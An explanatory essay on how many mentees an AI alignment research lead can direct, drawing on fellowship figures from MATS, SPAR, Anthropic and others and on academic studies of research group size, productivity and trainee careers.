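# How many mentees an alignment research lead can direct

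## What a research lead does for a mentee

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some researchers look for ways to supervise models more capable than their supervisors, some try to work out what happens inside a model, and some train models to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, which gives them a few months of paid research under someone experienced. One well-known fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow works forty hours a week for twelve weeks on one research project, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week with messages in between, hands in a research plan about halfway through and presents the work at a closing symposium.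 The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that fellow and mentor usually settle the project's scope together in the early weeks. The closing presentation is a poster. About three quarters of fellows then continue into an extension phase of six to twelve months, with more autonomy. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and aims at a public output such as a paper. More than 65% of its 200-odd fellows so far have published work from it.

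A research lead is an experienced researcher who chooses or approves the direction of other people's projects. Most fellowships call this person a mentor. A mentee is a junior researcher whose project a lead directs, though some programmes prefer "scholar" or "fellow". The ratio is the number of mentees one lead directs at once.

A ratio is workable if one more mentee would still add more than the lead and the other mentees would lose. A lead who gets good work out of five mentees may still do harm by taking a sixth, if the sixth's weekly hour takes attention that another mentee's project needs to survive. MATS reasoned in roughly this way in winter 2023–24, when it could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted. It allocated places by the value of one more scholar to each mentor, as Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in their retrospective on that cohort. An experienced mentor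 might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced one got a first, but a new mentor's first scholar might also be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

### From the choice of problem to the reference

A lead first helps the mentee settle on a research problem. In that winter cohort, some mentors assigned topics and others offered a list, but most often the mentor "shaped" what the scholar would do. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows pick one and develop it with them. Even a lead who only approves a problem has a good deal of responsibility for it, because twelve weeks leave little time to try another.

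A lead who helps design a mentee's experiments may spend most of that time choosing between proposed designs and fixing them. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who supervises many outside projects, describes his working norms in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). With people on their first research project, he often sets the direction himself and judges them mainly on execution. At the weekly meeting, the mentee presents plots and tables, then a prioritized list of possible next steps. The mentee prepares the list because, Perez says, people who know less about a project find it easier to rank proposals than to come up with them.

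The lead also judges the evidence, checking whether a duller explanation fits the result equally well and whether a sceptical reader would accept the claim. A related job is deciding when to abandon a line of work, which is hard for a mentee who has just spent five weeks on it. The lead reads drafts too. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for turning results into a paper, partly because writing reveals missing experiments. After reading a draft, the lead may therefore have to return to experimental design when the programme is nearly over.

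A research lead's last task is to write the mentee a reference. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that direct experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague, had become the dominant signal in hiring. Interviewees put little weight on ordinary academic letters ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). They wanted mentors to assess research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. A lead can write that kind of reference only about someone whose work they have watched fairly closely, and supervising mentees together doesn't reduce the time this takes.

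### Slow to learn, quick to use

The best argument that one person could do all this for eight people comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of models. He has worked with about sixty MATS scholars, according to MATS's profile of him, *Neel Nanda*.

In 2025 Nanda described a supervisor's main contribution as lending research taste, meaning judgement about which problems, experiments and next steps are worth pursuing. This includes choosing a project, but also sensing that an odd result deserves a day's work or that a planned experiment will be inconclusive whatever happens. Day-to-day coding and execution are crucial too, but a mentee can get better at those quickly, because bugs show up within minutes and many experiments return a result within hours or days. It may take months to find out whether the project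 was a good idea, so a junior researcher gets very little feedback on the larger decisions. Nanda compares this to training a neural network on too little data, with a mentor's answers serving as extra labelled examples.

Taste can be quick to use, though. Someone who has seen several projects fail for the same reason can recognise the next case in a few minutes. Suppose a mentee's forty-hour week produces four decisions the mentee cannot make well alone, and each takes fifteen minutes to discuss with the lead. The lead could then direct forty hours of research in one hour, and eight mentees on separate projects would take one working day a week. Nanda's practice fits this estimate, since he takes about eight mentees and meets them in pairs.

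Fifteen minutes is enough, however, only if the lead already knows the project. Perez asks for the complete background to any result that needs it, because he is involved in a lot of projects and has often forgotten the details of the experiment. One or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for another twelve hours or more. A lead who has the background can still judge a result quickly, but getting that background takes longer, and probably takes longer with each project the lead adds.

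Nanda also wants to teach mentees research taste, as well as supply it while they learn. He advises them to predict the mentor's answer before asking, to dig into the reasons when the prediction is wrong, and to paraphrase the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with the paraphrase. This seems like good advice, though it turns a two-minute answer into a much longer conversation. Even so, progress is slow. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated themselves on ten-point scales before and after the programme. Rocket and colleagues report an average gain of 1.35 points in research taste, compared with 1.53 in technical depth and 1.93 in knowledge of the field. On the taste scale, a 5 meant that a scholar could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and a 10 meant that they could lead a team. These are self-ratings over ten weeks and the differences are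 small, but taste improved least, as Nanda's account would predict.

Nanda's argument therefore supports a high number of mentees per lead when the lead mostly makes decisions that mentees can carry out unaided. He selects for such people, and past mentees have told him that he expects them to work independently. The argument supports a much lower number when mentees need to learn how to make the decisions themselves.

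### Directing, managing, teaching, co-authoring

Several other jobs look like directing a project, and people carry numbers over from them too easily.

A line manager is responsible for an employee's performance and for trying to retain that employee. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship on existential risk, found in 2023 that much of this does not apply over eight to twelve weeks, because there is less time to support a fellow's long-term growth and no need to retain anyone. ERA also split the remaining work between two people. The mentor adjusted the project's scope, discussed the subject matter and gave feedback on the output, while a research manager on staff tracked progress and dealt with bottlenecks. Management studies define span of control as the number of direct reports a manager has, but a direct report needs things from a manager that a fellow does not need from a research lead. Some of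 the manager's job still applies. Perez wants a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, to catch problems that nobody would raise in a group.

A research lead can teach more people than they can direct. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, Nanda ran a month of remote training for thirty people, with lectures, reading groups and sessions in which they watched him do research. Adding a listener to a lecture takes almost no extra work, but advice on whether to drop a particular experiment helps only one project, so the lead has to advise each project separately. MATS tells applicants who mainly want structured coursework to look elsewhere.

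A full co-author runs experiments and writes code. Leads sometimes do this too, but their names often appear on papers even when they don't, so author lists are a poor guide to who did what. Anthropic credits mentors separately when it describes some past projects. For example, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian carried out a study of AI agents exploiting flaws in blockchain contracts, and Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng mentored them. A lead who writes a third of the code on every project will have time for very few mentees, however good their research taste is.

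### Why a headcount misleads

Even among leads who only direct, the ratio of mentees to leads is a rough measure of load. A lead with six mentees split evenly between two projects has twice as many mentees as a lead with three mentees on separate projects, but fewer projects to direct.

| | Six mentees, two projects | Three mentees, three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 6 | 3 |
| Problems to choose and keep in mind | 2 | 3 |
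| Weekly project meetings | 2 | 3 |
| Papers to read in draft | 2 | 3 |
| People to get to know and write references for | 6 | 3 |

Measured by number of mentees, the first lead has twice the workload of the second, but the second has 50% more to do on most of the work that calls for taste. Counting only projects would also be wrong, because the first lead has more people to keep an eye on, and three people on a project can disagree with each other. A programme that wants to compare its leads needs to count both mentees and projects.

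The number of mentees a lead can direct also depends on what the mentees are there to do. *Picking mentors for research programmes* (2023), written by someone who had just been a MATS scholar, distinguishes mentors who want engineers to implement their experiments, something like research assistants for their own agenda, or near-independent researchers with ideas of their own. An engineer working on the lead's own experiment brings questions the lead was already thinking about. A near-independent researcher may need nothing for two weeks and then bring a problem the lead has never considered. Some scholars in that cohort wavered at the start because they had expected direction, while their mentors had expected them to find their own. At the far end of the range, Perez's ideal collaborator proposes better next steps than Perez would, so he does little more than approve them each week, and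 five such collaborators might well be less work than one beginner.

### Three aims that pull apart

Whether a ratio of mentees to leads is workable depends on the purpose of adding a mentee, which can be to increase research output, help the mentees grow, or advance the lead's own research. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort had all three aims. The benefits they reported most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their particular projects. However, many fewer mentors found that the programme had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors who hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

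The best number of mentees can depend heavily on the lead's aim. Suppose a lead has eight hours a week for all research, including their own, and each mentee would have a separate project. Suppose also that with one hour of direction a week, a project has an even chance of ending in a good paper, and the lead has time only to make decisions and pass them on. With two hours, the chance rises to two thirds, and the mentee can argue for a decision first and hear what was wrong with it. These figures are invented and ignore the time lost switching between projects. If the aim is papers, the lead should take eight mentees and expect four papers, since four mentees at two hours each would produce between two and three. If the aim is to train researchers who can choose their next problem without help, four mentees would be better. If the aim is the lead's own work, the lead should take one mentee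 or none.

The result depends heavily on how much the second hour helps. If it had made a good paper certain, four mentees would have matched the output of eight and learned more. People who disagree about the ratio of mentees to leads may often be disagreeing about the value of that hour, which surely varies with the kind of research.

A mentee's growth may deserve more weight than a count of papers would give it. The organisations that MATS interviewed in 2025 lacked senior people able to supervise, so a mentee who becomes a lead eases the shortage that makes high ratios tempting. Growth also seems to suffer when the lead has little time. In an analysis of its alumni, MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very limited time for their scholars or less experience of mentoring. Mentees also learn from their peers. In the same analysis, 72% of alumni called mentorship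 the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

Leads who take on another mentee usually cut back on their own research first. Asked what they would have had to give up for one more scholar, 95% of the winter 2023–24 mentors said progress on their own projects, and only 20% said time for their other scholars. Most of those mentors, though, had fewer scholars than the maximum they had asked for, and the 20% would presumably be higher among leads who had filled every place they wanted.

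## How many mentees leads take on now

Most alignment fellowships give a research lead one to four mentees. Their formats vary so much that three mentees in one programme may be far less work than three in another.

At LASR Labs, which runs for thirteen weeks in London, participants work full-time in teams of three or four. Each team writes one paper under an experienced supervisor, and LASR staff help with management. At AI Safety Camp, which runs online for three months, anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to lead a team, and the lead picks the members. According to its project proposal template, a normal team has three to five people including the lead, but a lead can ask for more or fewer if the project needs it.

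The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time, remote program run by the nonprofit Kairos, had 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025. SPAR tells mentors they can take as many mentees as they are excited about. It previously set no strict upper limit either, but advised mentors not to take more people than they could realistically give the attention they had promised.

MATS has the longest series of figures. For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues report 20 mentors in their opening summary but list 23 by name, so the cohort has two possible ratios of mentees to mentors.

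| Programme and term | Mentees | Leads | Mentees per lead | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, January–April 2027 | 3–4 in a team | 1 per team | 3–4 | Full-time, one paper per team |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | Full-time, many shared mentees |
| AI Safety Camp, normal team | 2–4 in a team | 1 per team | 2–4 | Online, one project per team |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 | 80 projects | 3.9 per project | Part-time, remote |
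| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | Full-time |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | Full-time |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 | Full-time |

SPAR's ratio is high, but its mentees work only five to twenty hours a week. The 3.9 people on an average project therefore work about as many hours in total as half a full-time fellow at the low end and two at the high end. Mentees per project is also only a rough measure of mentees per lead, since two mentors could share a project or one could run two. Before that round began, SPAR expected a little over 200 mentees on roughly as many projects as it ended up running. Mentors choose their own team sizes, so many presumably took more people than the organisers had planned for. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and Kairos has since said it expects well over 500 mentees in its latest round. That would again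 be almost four per project if the number of projects has held steady.

Other programmes promise each fellow a mentor without saying how many fellows share one. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, planned a cohort of about 25 for summer 2026. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) told applicants that each fellow would have a weekly one-to-one with an outside mentor and weekly support from a research manager. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, each with one primary mentor and an hour-long call every week. ERA looks for a suitable mentor only after it has accepted a fellow, so a lead would get a second fellow mainly when two projects happened to need the same expertise, and the ratio of fellows to mentors is probably close to one.

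Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, in Berkeley, listed 45 mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026, 34 of whom worked on strategy and governance. The current empirical cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says fellows meet a senior expert and a research manager every week, but this doesn't establish how many fellows each expert or manager has. Anthropic named 15 potential mentors "amongst others" for its own fellowship cohorts starting in May and July 2026. Two of the three past projects it described to applicants each had two fellows and two mentors. Even with one fellow per mentor on each project, a mentor can have a heavy load by working on several projects.

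### A hundred mentors for 120 fellows

MATS's ratio of fellows to mentors appears to have fallen from about three to 1.2 in two and a half years. Many of the hundred mentors share fellows, so the drop doesn't mean that leads now do less than half the work.

In summer 2026 MATS had a "megastream", in which mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations shared a single application. A stream is one lead or a group of leads together with their mentees. According to MATS, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows try some of them for about a week, and each fellow then joins a project. The researcher who pitched the project becomes its primary mentor, makes the main decisions at key milestones and is the first person to ask for advice. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors, some coming to meetings only as needed and others being as involved as the primary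 mentor.

Suppose ten mentors in such a stream have twelve fellows, who work in pairs on six projects. Two mentors are primary mentors on two projects each, and two more are primary mentors on one each. The remaining six co-mentor one project each. The stream has 1.2 fellows per mentor, the same as the MATS figure. But the four primary mentors have three fellows each on average, and two of them have four. If co-mentoring counts too, every fellow has two mentors and the average mentor advises 2.4 fellows.

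These numbers are invented, and the MATS totals would also fit if most leads had one fellow each. Some leads do have only one. In MATS's autumn 2026 programme, one biosecurity mentor planned to meet a single fellow for half an hour every Monday and Thursday. Two other researchers offered to supervise their fellows jointly, with the project determining which of them would be more involved. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, each fellow has an official mentor but may work with several, and spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A programme can reasonably count everyone who helps as a mentor when it wants to thank people, but to measure its leads' workload it should count fellows per primary mentor and list co-mentored projects separately.

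A ratio for one cohort also leaves out mentees from earlier cohorts. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. In 2026 MATS began moving to three cohorts a year, so extensions now overlap with more new arrivals. A lead who accepts two fellows in every cohort and keeps the usual three in four for a six-month extension would have five mentees on average at the start of each term, two new ones and three from the previous two cohorts. Dividing the new cohort's fellows by its mentors would give only two per lead. Five is not a typical load, though, because fellows in the extension work with more autonomy and probably few leads mentor in every cohort.

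Some leads mentor for more than one programme. Ethan Perez, for example, was a potential mentor for Anthropic's May and July 2026 cohorts and pitched projects in the MATS megastream that summer. Averages for each programme can therefore understate a lead's total, since a lead with two mentees in each of two programmes has four.

### The average lead and the average mentee

Even if every mentee is counted once and every lead is correctly identified, the average number of mentees per lead is lower than the size of a typical mentee's group, because large groups contain more of the mentees.

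If ten leads had 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 8 mentees, they would have 23 in total, an average of 2.3 per lead. If each mentee then reported how many people their lead directs, five would say 1, six would say 2, four would say 4 and eight would say 8, an average of 4.2 (97/23). The second average is higher because the two leads with more than two mentees have just over half of all the mentees.

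There is a general formula for the gap. If the average per lead is *m* and the variance of group size is *s*², the average mentee is in a group of

*m* + *s*² / *m*.

In the example the variance is 4.41, and 2.3 + 4.41 / 2.3 comes to 4.2. The two averages agree only when every lead has the same number of mentees. If the lead with eight mentees passed one to each of four leads who had one, the average per lead would still be 2.3, but the average mentee would be in a group of 2.7. A programme can therefore change its mentees' experience considerably without changing its published ratio.

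The average MATS mentor had 2.0 scholars in winter 2024–25, but the median scholar had a mentor with three, according to MATS's provisional numbers. Not all of the difference comes from uneven groups, because MATS counted two mentors who shared scholars as one mentor when calculating the median. In summer 2024 the median scholar shared a mentor with one other scholar, so by this measure groups grew between the two cohorts.

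One large stream can raise a cohort's average number of scholars per mentor. In winter 2023–24, ten of the thirty people in Neel Nanda's training phase went on to the research phase. If all ten worked under him, he had nearly one in six of the cohort's scholars, and the other 22 mentors on the list had about 2.4 each. A new lead who took the cohort's average of 2.7 as normal would then have been aiming a little high.

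A programme deciding how many leads to recruit needs the average number of mentees per lead. The average group size per mentee is more useful for judging how much attention mentees get, and the full list of group sizes is better still.

### How MATS sets a lead's number

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. On the application form, they gave the average number of scholars they expected to accept, and their answers added up to 223, or about 2.6 each. MATS expected to have about 80 places for scholars.

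MATS left much of the judgement about applicants to outside advisers. Its staff listed about a hundred possible advisers, invited about thirty and used the twelve who were available, including Perez and Nanda. The advisers mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. They could give each applicant an overall score out of ten, a minimum number of scholars and an ideal number, and say how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. Not every adviser gave all of this information. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three.

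MATS then generally accepted applicants who averaged seven or more, and some between five and seven to widen the range of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to bring the total close to 80 scholars. MATS based the number of scholars each mentor got partly on advisers' scores and recommended numbers. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former scholars. The average ranged from 1.3 scholars per mentor in governance to 2.6 in interpretability.

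Some mentors accepted fewer scholars than MATS had offered them. MATS gave places to other mentors and took more mentors from its waiting list, but still finished with 77 scholars instead of 80.

This seems a sensible way to allocate places, and it helps to ask for a minimum as well as an ideal because some projects aren't worth starting with one person. But an adviser's ideal number mixes several judgements. An adviser might suggest two scholars because the applicant would struggle to supervise three, or because that line of research deserves only two. Advisers who know an applicant mainly through papers may also have little idea how the applicant supervises. MATS can allocate scholars sensibly without separating these judgements, but a lead at another organisation who copies the resulting number also adopts all the judgements behind it.

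### Common practice is weak evidence of a limit

If most leads have two or three mentees, the history of MATS suggests that money is a major reason, so two or three may not be the most a lead can manage.

In winter 2023–24, MATS cut scholars' stipends from $40 an hour to $30, which Rocket and colleagues estimate made room for about 18 more scholars. At the old rate, the 23 mentors would have had about 45 scholars, or 2.0 each instead of 2.7. That difference came from the stipend cut, not from any change in the mentors' ability to supervise. Even at the lower rate, mentors got fewer scholars than they wanted, and the same may have been true a year later. If the 38 mentors in winter 2024–25 had asked for 2.6 scholars each, the average among mentor applicants, they would have wanted about 97, twenty more than took part.

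A shortage of applicants doesn't explain the low ratios. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented. Häberli and colleagues put Pivotal's usual acceptance rate at around 3%. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also risen.

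Programmes are also cautious, and probably should be. MATS's stated policy was to risk turning away a strong participant rather than admit a weak one, because it regarded mentors' time as the scarcest resource. A programme that follows this policy will tend to stop adding mentees before it reaches the point where another would not be worthwhile. Its ratio of mentees to mentors could then be well below the highest workable one without anyone finding out.

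In other programmes, the format largely determines how many mentees a lead takes on. LASR Labs puts three or four people in a team because they will write one paper together. This team size is useful evidence about how many people can share a paper, but not about how many separate projects a supervisor can track.

The mentors who turned down some of the funded places they were offered at MATS are better evidence of a limit. Their decisions suggest that another scholar wasn't worth the time to them, though they may also have failed to find another applicant they liked. MATS didn't report how many mentors did this or how many scholars they already had, which limits what other leads can learn from their decisions.

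The number of scholars mentors request is not a reliable guide to capacity either. The 223 scholars requested in the winter 2024–25 applications include those requested by people whom MATS rejected, and every applicant answered before knowing who their scholars would be. Some may have asked for a number they thought MATS would accept. At SPAR, mentors can take as many people as they like, but when a mentor takes too many, some of the harm falls on the other mentees. Mentors who choose freely can therefore take on more mentees than is workable, while tight budgets keep the number below that level.

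Some leads have eight or more mentees, so it is possible to direct that many. This doesn't show that an ordinary lead could, since Nanda had a month to see how his candidates worked before he chose among them. A first-time mentor who picks eight people from their application forms knows much less about how they work.

### What Anthropic's growth can tell us

Comparing the results of mentees whose leads had few mentees with those whose leads had many would help show whether leads have too many. Anthropic's fellowship can look like a rough test because it grew quickly and Anthropic has reported on fellows' publications more than once. While recruiting for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By autumn 2026, it said that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows had published work. Someone who already believed that mentors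 were overstretched might read these figures as a decline.

The two percentages measure different things, however. A fellow can produce a paper months before it is published, so the share who have published would be lower even if nothing else had changed. The later group also includes the earlier one, along with many people who had only just finished or were still working. Someone who started in July would still have been a fellow in October, when applications for the January cohort closed. If Anthropic included such people in its 200 fellows, the published share would be lower. For instance, if 40 of exactly 200 fellows had not yet had time to publish and 130 of the other 160 had published, the overall share would be 65%, but the share among those who had had time would be 81%.

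Anthropic's hiring figures also need care because they measure different things. The earlier figure is the share of fellows who had received a full-time offer (over 40%), and the later one is the share who joined the company (over 35%). Some people turn offers down, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller share of fellows received offers.

As the fellowship expanded, Anthropic added mentors in more areas of research, including AI security and model welfare (the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally), so each mentor may have had more fellows than before, the same number, or fewer. Projects in these areas may also take different amounts of time to produce a paper. A fair comparison would follow fellows for the same length of time after they finished, use one definition of a publication, and record how many other fellows each fellow's mentor had.

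## What studies of research groups found about size

Researchers have been comparing small university groups with large ones since at least the 1960s. Most counted papers and citations, and a few followed the careers of the people the groups trained. Larger groups publish more in total, but scientists who trained in them have been more likely to leave academia.

### What one more member adds

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 heads of research groups in British university biology departments and asked how many PhD students, technicians, postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but usually no permanent post) and other staff they had. The 398 usable replies (14%) all came from heads who had spent the previous five years at one institution. The average head had 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs and 1.2 other people. Cook and colleagues then counted the papers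 each head had published over those five years.

A straight line fitted the counts about as well as anything else they tried:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × *n*

Here *n* is the number of people in the group besides the head. Heads with nobody under them published about ten papers, and each added member was associated with about two more. Since 10.1 divided by 1.9 is 5.3, a head accounted for about as many papers as five average members. Cook and colleagues also tried two curved formulas, but neither fitted significantly better than the straight line.

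If one unit of output is what an average member adds, a group produces roughly 5 + *n*.

| Arrangement | People | Output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead, three mentees | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| One lead, six mentees | 7 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Two leads, three mentees each | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |

Giving the first lead three more mentees raises output from 8 to 11, or to 16 if those mentees come with their own lead.

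The formula gives no best group size. Each mentee adds one to total output, however large the group, while output per person falls from 5 for a lead working alone towards 1 for a very large group. Cook and colleagues call this pattern diminishing returns, because doubling a group less than doubles its papers. The term is a little misleading, since the tenth member adds as much as the second. The average falls only because the group still has one head, whose larger contribution is divided among more people.

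The 1.9 papers already account for the time that heads lost to supervising. If a PhD student's work leads to 2.5 papers over five years, but the head writes 0.6 fewer papers because of supervising, the group's total rises by 1.9. A lead who subtracts supervision time from the fitted slope therefore counts that loss twice. A lead can't work out the size of the loss from the slope, because a gain of 6 papers and a loss of 4.1 would also give 1.9.

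Taken literally, the line also implies that four leads would produce 32 units whether each had three mentees or one had all twelve, which is hard to believe. A more likely explanation is that heads who can manage twelve people tend to end up with twelve, while heads who would struggle with five stop at three. The line then describes what heads achieve at sizes they have mostly chosen or earned, and a programme that assigned twelve mentees to an ordinary lead could achieve far less than the line predicts.

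The figure of five members per head also depends on how papers were counted. Cook and colleagues searched by the head's name, so a postdoc's paper without the head on it didn't count, while the head got credit for any member's paper they had co-authored. Heads with no group also worked with others, and in an earlier version of the paper their publications averaged 12.3 authors. David Currie, one of the referees, objected in PeerJ's *Review History* (2015) that the slope measures what a member adds to a team that already has a head. Nobody had observed the postdocs without a head. The result is therefore better evidence about adding a member than about how productive heads are compared with members.

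A member's position also matters. Each postdoc was associated with 3.48 more papers over five years and each PhD student with 1.53, so three postdocs were associated with slightly more papers than six PhD students. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in papers between groups, so the number of people a lead has is, alone, a weak guide to how much the group will publish.

Cook and colleagues concluded that funders should pay for more heads with small groups, unless a member costs less than 20% of what a head does. The straight line gives nearly the same threshold, since one member is worth about 19% of a head. But their advice depends on more good heads being available, and they acknowledge that recruiting more would probably lower the average quality. Alignment programmes are usually short of experienced leads, so many have to choose between giving the same lead three mentees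 or six. If the aim is to produce papers, the straight line supports choosing six.

### Claims of a best size

People still cite 10 to 15 as the ideal group size, a figure that comes from the same research. In a preprint that Cook and colleagues posted in January 2015, citations and the standing of the journals that accepted the papers were highest for groups of that size. Grant reported the figure in The Scientist, in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate*, along with the doubts of a microbiologist, Mark Pallen. Currie then pointed out in his review that the peak depended on a very small number of large groups. Cook and colleagues reanalysed the data on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, and the published version has no peak. In that version, doubling a group's size is associated with about 9% more citations per paper, and size explains only about 2% of the variation.

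In *Size, age and productivity of scientific and technical research groups*, Cohen (1991) rechecked the data behind several other claims of a best size and also found problems. One author had advised keeping most applied laboratories in Pakistan below 100 scientists, because output per scientist seemed to drop as they grew. But the early figures covered two years each and the later ones a single year, so the smaller, earlier staff looked about twice as productive as they were. Another team had reported that research efficiency rose exponentially with size, after treating all 125 authors at IBM as one team. When Cohen recalculated the relationship from their 18 published data points, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

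Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, similarly found that papers per laboratory rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year and then fell. The agency began scrutinizing grants for well-funded laboratories more closely, but Cook and colleagues point out that Berg gave no statistical evidence that the maximum was real.

Cohen concluded that a group's output is proportional to its size. He counted publications from 127 laboratories, with between one and 46 scientists each, at three biomedical institutions in New York, Bethesda and London. Each additional scientist was associated with about 1.1 more publications a year, whatever the size of the laboratory. He found no reliable evidence of a size that maximised output per person.

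Cohen and Cook agree that there is no peak, but they disagree about how much a lead adds to output. If output is proportional to the number of people, two leads with three mentees each produce 8 units and one lead with six produces 7, so a second lead adds no more than another mentee would. Cohen's counting method may explain part of the disagreement. He included every publication by anyone in the laboratory, which gives members credit for work they did without the head, and he left out technicians. Cook and colleagues suggested in their preprint that the field mattered too. Cohen studied laboratory-heavy fields in which a scientist can do little without a group, whereas their sample included theoretical biologists, who can publish a great deal alone. Much alignment research needs only a computer and access to models, so an alignment lead is probably more like a theoretical biologist. If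 so, another lead would add as much as several mentees, though five is still a guess.

### How large a department can usefully grow

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, did find a size at which something changes. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If each person contributes *a* on average and each pair adds *b* by working together, the group's strength is

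*S* = *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2

Dividing a group's total research quality by its size, *N*, gives the quality per person, which rises in a straight line as the group grows. But people can work closely with only so many colleagues, so above some size, which Kenna and Berche call *N*c, the group splits into smaller ones and quality per person rises more slowly.

They estimated that size from the British government's 2008 assessment of university research, in which experts graded each university's work by subject. For each subject, they plotted quality against size and fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, placing the bend where the fit was best. In applied mathematics, with data from 45 universities, the bend came at 12.5 people, give or take 1.8. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) lists rounded values for many subjects, including these.

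| Subject | Upper critical size |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 13 ± 2 |
| Biology | 21 ± 4 |
| Physics | 25 ± 5 |
| Chemistry | 36 ± 13 |
| Computer science | 11 ± 5, 33 ± 9 or 49 ± 10 |

A "group" here means everyone whom a university entered for assessment in one subject, so the figure of 25 is not a limit on how many people one physicist can supervise. Most members were permanent staff, and many would have had students of their own. Berche and colleagues acknowledge that this definition misses the arrangement, common in Germany, in which a group forms around one senior professor. The model also considers pairs of colleagues, of which there are 78 in a group of thirteen, whereas a lead with twelve mentees has only twelve people to direct.

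The values are uncertain even for departments. A single straight line fits the chemistry data nearly as well as two, and computer science has three candidate values, perhaps because its theoretical and empirical researchers work differently. Strong departments also attract staff, which would make size and quality rise together even if nobody gained from having more colleagues. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but think it has less influence than the gain from having more colleagues.

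The same model gives a lower threshold, based on where one extra researcher would add most. In a group smaller than *N*c, a newcomer contributes their own work and improves everyone else's, so the gain increases with the group's size. In a group larger than *N*c, the newcomer adds little beyond their own work. The two gains are equal at half of *N*c, or about six people in applied mathematics. A new researcher would add less to a group below that size than to a large one.

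These figures can help an alignment programme decide how many researchers to put in one office, but not how many mentees each lead should have. MATS alumni valued their peers highly, and a fellow with nobody nearby to talk to might well do worse under the same lead.

### What becomes of the trainees

Paper counts don't show how a large group affects its members. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) linked mentorship records to publication records. The data covered 1.5 million scientists and 1.8 million mentorships in chemistry, physics and neuroscience, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*, a summary of a Nature news story. Between the 1980s and 1995, the rate of survival in academia was 38–48% lower for trainees from large groups than for those from small groups.

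Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe the method in an earlier version with 309,654 scientists, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. For each mentee, they counted the mentor's trainees who graduated within five years before or after that mentee, including the mentee. They then ranked the mentees who graduated in each year by this number. The top quarter were classed as coming from "big" groups and the bottom quarter from "small" ones, so the cutoffs moved as groups grew over the decades. A mentee "survived" if they trained at least one mentee of their own within 25 years.

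Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reports that in physics in 1990, 61% of mentees from small groups stayed in academia, compared with 33% of those from big groups. Everyone in the comparison had already finished their training, so the difference doesn't show whether doctoral students with busy supervisors were less likely to complete their degrees.

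Among those who stayed, people from big groups had more citations a year and went on to train more people. Small groups could still do better on average because more of the trainees from big groups had left. Suppose, with invented citation figures, that survivors from small groups average 10 citations a year, survivors from big groups average 14, and everyone else gets none. At the physics survival rates, 100 trainees from small groups would collect 610 citations a year and 100 from big groups would collect 462. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, with small groups ahead across all mentees and big groups ahead among survivors. (In chemistry, big groups led on the number of people trained even across all mentees.) Someone who judges a famous lead only by the alumni who stayed will therefore overlook the larger number who left.

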